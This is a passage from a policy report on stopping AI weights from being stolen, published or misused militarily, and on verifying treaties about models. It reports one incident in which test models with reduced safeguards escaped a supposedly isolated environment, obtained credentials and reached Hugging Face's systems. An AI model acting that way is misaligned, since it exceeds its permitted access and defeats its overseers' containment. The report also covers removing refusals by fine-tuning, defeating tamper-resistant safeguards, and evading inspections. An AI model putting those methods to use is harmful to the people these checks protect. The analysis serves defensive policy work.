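| No image in the set resembles a picture on an agreed list | Yes, as far as the agreed measure of resemblance is reliable |
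| The recogniser scores below an agreed level at finding people | Yes, on pictures that the rival chooses after the army has sealed the weights |
| The images show only armoured vehicles | Only if both sides trust whoever or whatever inspected them |
| No other secret data influenced the recogniser | No |
| The army has no other recogniser | No |

The proof of resemblance requires the rival to hand over the pictures it is worried about. If the rival suspects that the army stole photographs of an unannounced vehicle, handing them over would reveal the vehicle to the army, which might not have known about it.

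Someone has to vouch for what the images show. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a scheme in which an authority certifies datasets and a developer proves that a model's answers are tied to a certified dataset. For a hospital, the authority might be a regulator. Two hostile armies have no obvious equivalent, but they could agree on a public classifier, and the army that trained the model could prove that the classifier labelled every image as a vehicle. That army would then have an incentive to find images that the classifier gets wrong.

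The claim that no other secret data played a part fails for a more basic reason. The army could train 1,000 recognisers on harmless pictures, test them all on its secret images and keep the best. Every step in the chosen model's training would be genuine, and its training set would contain none of the secret images, but the army would have used those images to choose the model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which verifies that a training run followed its plan but not how the developer arrived at the plan.

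For a rival worried about attacks on people, a detector's score at finding people in fresh pictures is probably more useful than any fact about its training images. A detector trained only on vehicles might still pick out people if the model it was built from could, and the free YOLOv10 models recognise people among their 80 categories. A low score is direct evidence that the detector doesn't pick out people, although it can't rule out hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the rival didn't test.

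The army would have to restrict the rival's questions. If the rival could ask for the score on its own camouflaged tanks, it would learn which camouflage worked.

### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on data produced by other models or simulators, which weakens even a technically perfect proof of non-use. Suppose the army trains an image generator on its secret thermal pictures, uses it to make 50,000 new ones and trains the recogniser only on those. The army could prove that none of the secret pictures is in the recogniser's training set. But the recogniser may still have learned where the armour is thinnest, because the generator can reproduce that information in the new pictures.

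Labels can carry information in the same way. The army could train a model on classified data, then use it to draw the labeling boxes on public photographs. Inspectors who looked at the photographs would find nothing secret.

Tests on the finished model don't help much either. A membership test checks whether a model was trained on particular items, but the recogniser was never trained on the original footage. A marker planted in the stolen footage might survive in the generated pictures, but nobody could rely on that. A comparison of weights would correctly link the recogniser to the free detector but miss its link to the generator, which contributed only training pictures.

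Synthetic data could help with verification because an army might show a rival simulated images when it would never show real ones. The rival could then repeat the training itself, but it would still have to ask how the army made the simulator. The disclosure would be useful if engineers had built the simulator from public photographs, but if they had used measurements of a captured tank, the model would still depend on secret data.

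A rule about training data therefore has to say how far back it applies. Under a rule like China's draft, officials would have to decide whether text counts as "important data" if the model that wrote it was trained on important data. If it doesn't count, a developer can escape the rule by having a model rewrite the data. If it does, the developer has to document every model that produced any of its training text, even though that text includes millions of web pages that don't say whether a person wrote them.

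## What does it take to stop weights from being copied?

A complete training record can't stop anyone from copying the finished file, and copying takes very little time. The size of a weights file is

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The 2.8 trillion weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, can transfer them in about 19 minutes. This time and those below assume the link runs at full speed.

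| File | Size | 10-gigabit link | 100-megabit office connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same weights squeezed to 2.5 bits | 0.9 terabytes | 12 minutes | 19 hours |
| 35 billion weights at 4 bits | 18 gigabytes | 14 seconds | 24 minutes |
| An onboard model | 50 megabytes | 0.04 seconds | 4 seconds |

Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) lists the file published by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, at 1.56 terabytes. This is larger than the formula gives, partly because the 4-bit format listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also stores a scaling number for every 32 weights.

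Someone who steals 8 kg of plutonium has to carry a lump of metal slightly bigger than a drinks can past radiation detectors, and the next inventory check will reveal the loss. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and they can also leave a building as encrypted traffic that looks like any other.

A defender can detect copying mainly by the volume of data being sent out. If a typical chatbot answer takes 4 kilobytes, a 1.4-terabyte file is as large as 350 million answers. That would stand out on a single connection, but much less in the total traffic of a service that sends a billion answers a day, so limits on outgoing data have to apply to each connection separately, as they did in the Diffusion Rule. An onboard model is only about as large as a dozen phone photographs, so no such limit would protect it.

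### Theft

The usual standard for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that level should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 and a few days |
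| 2 | A professional hacker | $10,000 and a few weeks |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | 10 people, $1 million and several months |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, $10 million and a year |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years |

Controlling weights as weapons means stopping states from copying them, which requires security level 4 or 5. RAND's advice for reaching these levels includes keeping few copies, limiting who can access them, and running the models on isolated computers with very limited connections to the outside. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that level 5 would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies.

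No leading developer appears to have shown publicly that it has reached level 4. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold its weights and required a second person to approve certain kinds of access. It said the measures should stop most attackers, but it did not aim to stop the most capable state groups or some sophisticated insiders.

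The known leaks took far less than a state's resources. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but they were still posted on 4chan. In 2022, hackers broke into the company NovelAI and posted its image generator. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral posted a compressed copy of a Mistral model, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. The public knows about these cases because somebody posted the files. An intelligence service would keep its copy secret, so the lack of a confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened.

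Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year, starting in 2022. Google didn't find out until late 2023, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026. The files weren't weights, but an insider could copy weights in the same way if nobody limited how much data they could transfer.

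A developer's own models can also get past its barriers. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody reported stolen weights, but a company could make the same mistake about the computers that hold its weights.

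### Open release: the case of Kimi K3

Security is irrelevant once a developer decides to publish a model's weights. In July 2026, in the days between Kimi K3's release and the publication of its weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability and found that it fell well short of the best closed models.

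*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24 percent, and The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Much of the gap came from the last and most serious step, running the attacker's own code, which Kimi K3 never managed and the best closed models managed about half the time.

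The simulated company network has about 20 computers. Breaking all the way through it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. On average, it reached step 17, while the strongest closed models reached step 28.5. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success means that a model can break into small, badly protected networks once it has a foothold. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

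Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Willison found that by the end of the day, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Other people began to make smaller copies, such as *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores most of the weights at about 2.5 bits each.

Running the model still takes expensive equipment. Notebookcheck suggests an Nvidia server with 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory, which is slightly too little for the published file but more than enough for a 2.5-bit copy. A company, a university or an intelligence service can afford such a server, but few hobbyists can.

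The reassuring part of the July assessment was out of date in less than five months. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, one of the two models that the American government had closed to foreigners in June. The institute used three new simulated networks with better security, including live antivirus software. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference too small to mean anything. Neither model got through the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight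 AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

In June, the US government treated an ability as too dangerous for a Canadian to use, and by November anyone with a suitable server could download a model that came close to matching it. These tests cover attacks on networks, though, and don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up at writing exploits for browsers.

The delay between closed and open models is fairly steady. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that it was four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and the December results fit that estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar delay using a different index and a different model, GLM-5.3. AISI regards the delay as time for defenders to find and repair flaws using the best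 closed models. Those months make a control on closed weights worth having, provided that defenders get access to the models.

### Armies that use open models

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's LLaMA to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. They fine-tuned a version with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this against the Chinese army. Meta dismissed the model as outdated, and within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

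Chinese forces have since turned to Chinese models. Reuters found in October 2025 that about a dozen of the army's procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Research papers, tenders and trade displays are good evidence that an army wants these tools, but poor evidence that the tools work in combat.

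Open vision models have a clearer record of military use. Ukrainian developers already fine-tune them on combat footage for drones used in the war. Withdrawing those models now would achieve nothing, because detectors like YOLOv10 are widely copied and cheap to train.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes an American debate between people worried about Chinese misuse of American open models and people who defend openness on principle. The worry makes less sense now than when the best open models were American. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open models are now Chinese, so an American ban on open release would take little away from the Chinese army.

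### Distillation through a public interface

Distillation requires neither stolen nor published weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic cited matching network addresses, account details and patterns in the requests, along with confirmation from other companies. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

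Outsiders can't check most of this, because the logs belong to Anthropic. Its account is detailed, but the company competes with the firms it accuses and has argued for tighter controls on China.

Whether these numbers are large depends on how the buyer uses the answers. At 2,000 word fragments each, 13 million answers would be 26 billion fragments, a tiny share of the trillions used in pretraining. But distillation usually happens after pretraining, when good examples matter more than volume. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models R1's style of reasoning. By that standard, the exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could have made a significant difference, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek probably mattered much less.

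Critics replied that distillation is a standard technique, and that American developers had trained on other people's writing without asking. Both points are relevant to whether a model's output should count as protected technology, but neither addresses the false accounts.

The argument became more heated after Kimi K3 appeared. Lawfare reported that the Trump administration was considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict what American firms could sell it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the listings and thought they were meant to protect investment in American models.

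Anthropic published its figures five months before Kimi K3 came out, so we can't tell from them how much of that model came from Claude. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse at hacking than at other things. This is plausible, because the closed models' safeguards block many requests for exploits, which would leave a rival few such answers to learn from. If so, safeguards against misuse also protect a little against copying. But Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on simulated networks within months, which suggests that Moonshot found another way to train its models to hack.

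Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive by verifying customers, looking for thousands of accounts that send similar requests, and showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. None of these measures stops a patient buyer who spreads requests over many resellers, because each answer is what an honest customer would receive.

Sanctions on the companies would raise the cost further, but Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, doubts that they would change much. Chinese cities compete to subsidise AI companies, and one development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of computing costs on Chinese chips and 30 percent on others. American chip controls push companies towards Chinese chips and the priorities of a state that rewards them for getting new abilities from any available source, including American models. This leads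 to calls for tighter controls, which continue the cycle. Sun accepts that prosecutions deter particular crimes, such as running fraudulent accounts, and that the cycle would break if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models.

Sun partly concedes that companies might distill American models simply because the models are good and easy to reach, which would weaken this argument. Closing accounts would then help regardless of what Chinese cities subsidised, although the companies could still train their own models or start from open ones.

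### Capture of a weapon that carries its model

An enemy who recovers a weapon also gets any model inside it. Guidance systems have long had this problem. In 1958 an American-made Sidewinder missile hit a Chinese fighter over the Taiwan Strait without exploding, and the pilot landed with it stuck in the aircraft. Soviet engineers took a few years to build their own version. An enemy who recovers a drone with unencrypted weights can copy them in seconds and needs only a similar computer to run them.

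The enemy may care more about defeating the model than using it. With the weights, engineers can run the model on thousands of pictures of a truck under different nets and paint, and calculate which patterns make it miss the truck. They could do some of this by watching the drones in action, but much more slowly. The drone's owner can respond by retraining the model, which both armies in Ukraine already do regularly.

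Armies can't prevent capture when they use these weapons in such numbers. Each of the 50,000 Shrikes with a guidance module carries a complete copy of its model into enemy territory, and some will crash or fail to explode. Frontier models are safer from capture because commanders run them in data centres, but a larger drone could carry an 18-gigabyte general-purpose model.

### Who can still act after publication

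Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places where a few companies stand between a technology and its users.

Before weights are published, the best place to stop copying is at the developer. American officials would probably need a new law to intervene there, since Mark and Scher conclude that an agency's authority over AI research must come from Congress. They couldn't intervene at Moonshot, whose plans to publish fall under China's rules on open release.

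Once a model's weights are published, a government could act against websites that host them, companies that run the model for others, and owners of the chips it needs. Targeting websites is the least effective option, because the weights can be copied again from any copy that remains. Targeting companies that run the model is more promising, because most people who want to use Kimi K3 will rent access instead of buying a server, and a provider can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) agrees that firms providing access are often best placed to act, although it calls for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims.

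Moonshot itself uses this chokepoint for commercial reasons. Its licence requires any business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year to make a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Large cloud companies will probably comply because Moonshot could sue them, but a criminal group or an army has no such reason to comply.

Controls on the supply of chips are harder to evade but much less precise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. This could hinder a Chinese company that wants to serve a model to millions of people, but it wouldn't stop someone from using a model for a single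 attack. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights to process each fragment of text, which takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Processing 100 million fragments, the limit in the British and American network test, therefore takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. An eight-chip server doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second on each chip would need less than two hours. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, it would finish within a day.

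These chokepoints therefore work against casual misuse of very large models. States with their own chips can avoid them, and so can anyone using a model small enough to run on a desktop computer or a drone.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restriction can make people less safe. If governments block access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can monitor them. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Countries with few AI chips would suffer most, because they can't train their own models and would have to send their data to foreign companies.

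Customers looked for alternatives after Lutnick's order in June. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own systems, as Lawfare reported.

This evidence shows that restrictions push some users to other models, but it doesn't show that the total danger rises. An attacker who moves from Mythos 5 to a weaker model is harder to watch but also less capable. Defenders may gain more from the attacker's reduced capability than they lose from reduced monitoring, at least until open models catch up. The paradox is strongest where an equally good open model already exists, because a restriction then burdens honest users while barely hindering attackers.

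Other writers reject the choice between a ban and no rules. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt these models from requirements to reduce foreseeable risks. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also look for a path between open and closed models. Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open-weight models that could compete with Chinese ones. According to Just Security, export controls can buy time and protect a few sensitive military technologies but can no longer determine which country leads.

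### Training open models to resist misuse

Hedlin's proposal depends on whether a published model can stay safe when someone tries to change it. Ordinary safeguards currently can't withstand such attempts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undermined a model's refusals. The experiment worked on an open model and, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, on a closed one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open models leaves the underlying weakness in place. Unlike the publisher of an open model, however, OpenAI can inspect the examples, reject the job or close the account.

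In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make safeguards harder to remove. During training, they simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail. The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of such fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues later found that modest changes to the attack, such as a different random order of the data, could defeat the method.

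Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models' other abilities didn't suffer, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text restored little of the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

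Removing dangerous material from training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good programming assistant, but a model that can find and repair flaws in software already has most of what an attacker wants. The method works least well for drones, because a detector that has never seen a tank can learn to recognise one in minutes from a few thousand pictures, and learning new objects is a normal ability for a detector.

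### Encrypting weights to particular chips

A developer can also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can run them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a chip starts, it produces a signed report of the software it is running. The developer's server checks the report and, if the report passes, sends the chip a key to decrypt the weights. The chip then decrypts them inside its protected area. A thief who copies the file from a disk gets only scrambled data. Some of Nvidia's data-centre chips already support this, with little loss of speed for large models.

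The protection is much weaker against someone who physically controls the server. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign such reports. They could then make an unprotected Nvidia system appear protected. Chip-locked weights on a customer's premises are therefore fairly safe from remote hackers and dishonest clerks, but not from a government with a laboratory.

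*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes using similar hardware to make open release safer. Weights would be widely available to download, but chips would keep verifiable usage records and limit unapproved work. Manufacturers in several countries would have to cooperate, and the controls would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use without them. The controls would also have to work almost perfectly, because a person who decrypts the weights once can post an unencrypted copy that runs on any older chip.

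Weights on drones are even harder to protect. A jammed drone can't contact a server for permission, so it has to carry its own decryption key. Nvidia's Jetson modules can store a key in the chip and refuse to start altered software, and the drone's maker can keep decrypted weights only in memory that goes blank when the power fails. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently used no such protection. With these protections, an enemy who recovers a drone can still spend months attacking the chip. In 2021 Bittner and colleagues bypassed the start-up protection of an earlier Nvidia chip, the Tegra X2, by briefly disturbing its voltage. Even if the maker gives every drone a different key, the enemy has to break only one, because every drone carries the same weights.

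## Could inspectors verify a treaty about models?

States that can't stop weights from spreading might still agree on which models they may train or use, and send inspectors to check. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 with a neutron detector, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz write that the detector caused little disruption to the missile bases.

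Fujimoto and Benz find no measurement for AI comparable to the neutron readings that inspectors used to tell two missiles apart. The neutrons came from the nuclear material itself, so new paint or false paperwork could not change the result. The reading identified the missile without revealing how to build its warheads, and nobody could turn one missile into the other in the hour after the inspectors left.

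### Two drones with different software

Suppose a treaty allows drones that strike a vehicle chosen by a pilot but bans drones that pick out people on their own. Two Shrike drones leave the same production line with the same airframe, camera, processor and weight, but one runs the permitted software and the other the banned software.

An inspector would learn very little about what a model detects by measuring each processor's power use or temperature. A truck detector and a person detector of the same design do almost exactly the same arithmetic on every image and differ only in the numbers in their weights.

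Reading a model's weights doesn't settle whether it complies with a treaty. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a network down into parts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. An inspector can still test how a drone behaves, or check that it carries a file both states already know.

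### Checking the fingerprint of a weapon's software

Checking the file is the simpler job. The inspector would compare hashes, the digital fingerprints of files, and an inspection could run as follows:

1. Each state declares a hash for every software package its drones may carry, covering the weights, the guidance program and the settings.
2. The inspector picks drones at random from a depot.
3. With the drone switched off, the inspector connects a reader to its storage and computes the hash of what is there.
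4. The inspector compares the result with the declared hashes.

If the hash of the drone's software matches the declared hash, the drone held the declared software, including every weight, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern hash function. Comparing the hashes takes seconds and doesn't require the inspector to see the weights.

The device that reads the model and computes its hash has to be separate from the drone. If the drone's own software computed the hash, someone could alter it to return a stored copy of the declared model's hash. Requiring a different computation at each inspection would still not expose a drone that stored the declared model but flew with another. A drone with 64 gigabytes of storage has room for more than 1,200 models of 50 megabytes, so the inspector has to account for everything in storage.

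The host state may fear that the reader will copy the weights or plant malicious code. Baker and colleagues consider the same problem for monitoring devices in data centres. They suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the host take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

The inspector can open a random sample of the drones instead of all of them. If 5 percent of the 50,000 Shrikes carried undeclared software, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that did. If only 100 carried it, the inspector would need a sample of about 1,500 for the same chance.

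A bigger problem is that a match only confirms what is on the weapon at the time of the check. An army can load a 50-megabyte model in seconds, perhaps the night before an attack. Lamberth and Scharre suggest either fitting weapons with devices that alert inspectors whenever the software changes, or having the manufacturer build the permitted code into read-only memory or a specialised chip.

Both remedies have drawbacks. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an army might improve its software just before a conflict, and that other states could take the resulting alert as a sign of cheating. Permanent code might suit a missile that sits in storage for ten years, but targeting models in Ukraine need regular retraining. A mechanic could also unplug the guidance module on a Shrike and fit another.

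The inspector also can't find models that the army didn't declare. A banned model could be on a laptop in another city. American inspectors watched the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years to see what came out, but someone can send a model out of a factory over any internet connection.

Even the hashes can reveal which models an army still uses. An enemy could hash the model from a crashed drone and look for a match in the declaration. If it found one, it would know that it was worth designing camouflage against that model. To prevent this, the army could mix a secret random number into each hash, but the inspector's reader would then need the number, and the army would have to be sure the reader couldn't leak it.

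The hash also doesn't show what the model can do. The states would have to test the declared software first, for instance on pictures that the rival chooses after the army has committed to the weights. Inspectors would then use the hash to confirm that the drones carry the version that passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets out the same requirement for large models, that a test is useful only if the tested model is the one in service. For drones, the test has to include the guidance program and its settings, because a free YOLOv10 detector can recognise people and one line in a settings file might determine whether the drone attacks them.

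Lamberth and Scharre consider intrusive inspection a weak option until states solve the problem of fast updates. Their three alternatives are to limit physical features, control computing hardware, or regulate behaviour that other states can see. For example, states could agree on how uncrewed warships should act near other vessels, whatever software they run. But an update could change that behaviour too, and outsiders could not observe the role of AI in a nuclear command centre.

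### Six layers of evidence for large data centres

Inspectors have more to inspect when a model needs a large data centre. Baker and colleagues studied rules on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 3,200 chips would do about 10^25 FLOP in three months, so their methods begin to apply at roughly the scale of the European threshold.

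In their scheme, a government or company declares its large data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors then have to establish that

- the declared training and use really happened as described;
- the models, data and code involved comply with the treaty;
- the declared data centres did no other large jobs;
- no large data centre is missing from the declaration.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each could support all four conclusions without the others.

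| Layer | What inspectors would learn from it | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Many flaws are permanent once the chip is made |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Needs new devices and new methods of analysis | The strongest version requires redesigned hardware around the chips |
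| Power meters and other sensors | How much work the chips did, alongside re-runs of declared jobs | Needs research, sensors and computers both sides trust | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files and human sources | States already do this | Other parties may be unable to check it |

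Chip security has a poor record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's chip security technologies in 2024. If existing chips proved too insecure for verification, their owners might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million new chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so replacing all the data-centre chips in use today would cost far more.

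Network taps and sensors avoid much of this expense because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. But a tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared job.

With sensors, the difficulty is that chips are rarely fully busy. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's useful output can be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical maximum. One of their methods counts how much chip time the declared work can explain:

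chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × best achievable efficiency)

Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips declares three months of training at 40 percent efficiency, and the inspectors believe that 50 percent was achievable. The declared work then accounts for only 80 percent of the chip-hours. The rest is equivalent to 2,000 chips running for three months, which could do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency has improved sixfold a year, that is enough to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025. But the company may really have achieved only 40 percent, and the inspectors can't tell from the meters alone whether it was inefficient or cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest companies reach the expected efficiency, or comparing detailed patterns of power use with those of the declared job.

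The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology, and large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on its first Gemini models lists 1,254. A whistleblower programme could require every relevant employee to spend the same amount of time at an office run by the inspectors, so that the employer couldn't tell who had talked. Baker and colleagues warn that fewer people will know about a violation as AI takes over more of the engineering. A secret military project would probably also choose its staff for loyalty.

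Baker and colleagues describe readiness mainly by unsolved problems rather than years. In early 2025, most of these problems were getting little or no work. The exceptions included devices that monitor AI chips and enforce rules on them, which received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and related hardware, which was expected to receive another $2–10 million.

A cheat will look for the easiest of the four checks to defeat. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator will hide a data centre and face a 40 percent risk. More layers would help. Three independent sources of evidence, each with a 40 percent chance of revealing it, would together have a chance of

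1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 78 percent

The true figure would be lower if one precaution defeated several layers. For instance, keeping the project to 50 trusted people would make whistleblowers, revealing interviews and human intelligence sources less likely.

### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari compared 20 hardware-related methods for monitoring AI computing, verifying statements about it or enforcing rules on it, and graded each by maturity. Some methods span more than one grade because their versions differ in maturity.

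| Maturity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, export controls |
| Needs engineering | A register of chips, locating chips by signal timing, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters in chips, proofs of training, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments sign a digital approval |

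Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are among the least mature. For example, software can use power and network readings to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy when users cooperate. But nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their training.

Locating chips is closer to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a random question and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could defeat the check by answering from somewhere else.

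Tamper-resistant on-chip counters are much further off. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's low-level software can access them. Ansari cites estimates that a tamper-resistant system would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work had started in 2026, inspectors could start relying on it sometime between about 2031 and 2034.

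*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about one design, in which a secure processor sits beside an AI chip and checks what it does. An enclosure around both could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The system's designers, whom Ansari quotes, expect strong protection against physical attack to take several years. Both estimates could be right if the early version is less secure.

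Another option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. Chips that train a model together must exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, every exchange is 200 gigabytes. A chatbot's answer takes a few kilobytes, so the group could answer users but would struggle to join a large training run. New training methods weaken this control by exchanging data less often. Ansari notes that the computers that trained INTELLECT-1, the model built across three continents, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

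Treaty designs already assume some hardware that is not yet available. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose an international "pause button" that would stop training above an agreed amount of compute. They would enforce it with tools such as chips that halt after a set number of operations and chips that need regular digital licences to keep working, and they acknowledge that not all of these tools are ready to deploy.

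Ansari argues that such hardware need not be unbreakable if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as with the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. This standard is sensible for large clusters, because a state would have to alter thousands of chips to hide a large run. It protects less against a backdoor that the factory puts into every chip. And if altering one server is enough to copy a model's weights, inspectors may find the traces only after the copy is made.

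### Accounting for every running copy

A treaty might also restrict what a finished model does, for example by forbidding attacks on hospitals' computers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors can check such a rule only if they know about every running copy of the model and each copy is monitored.

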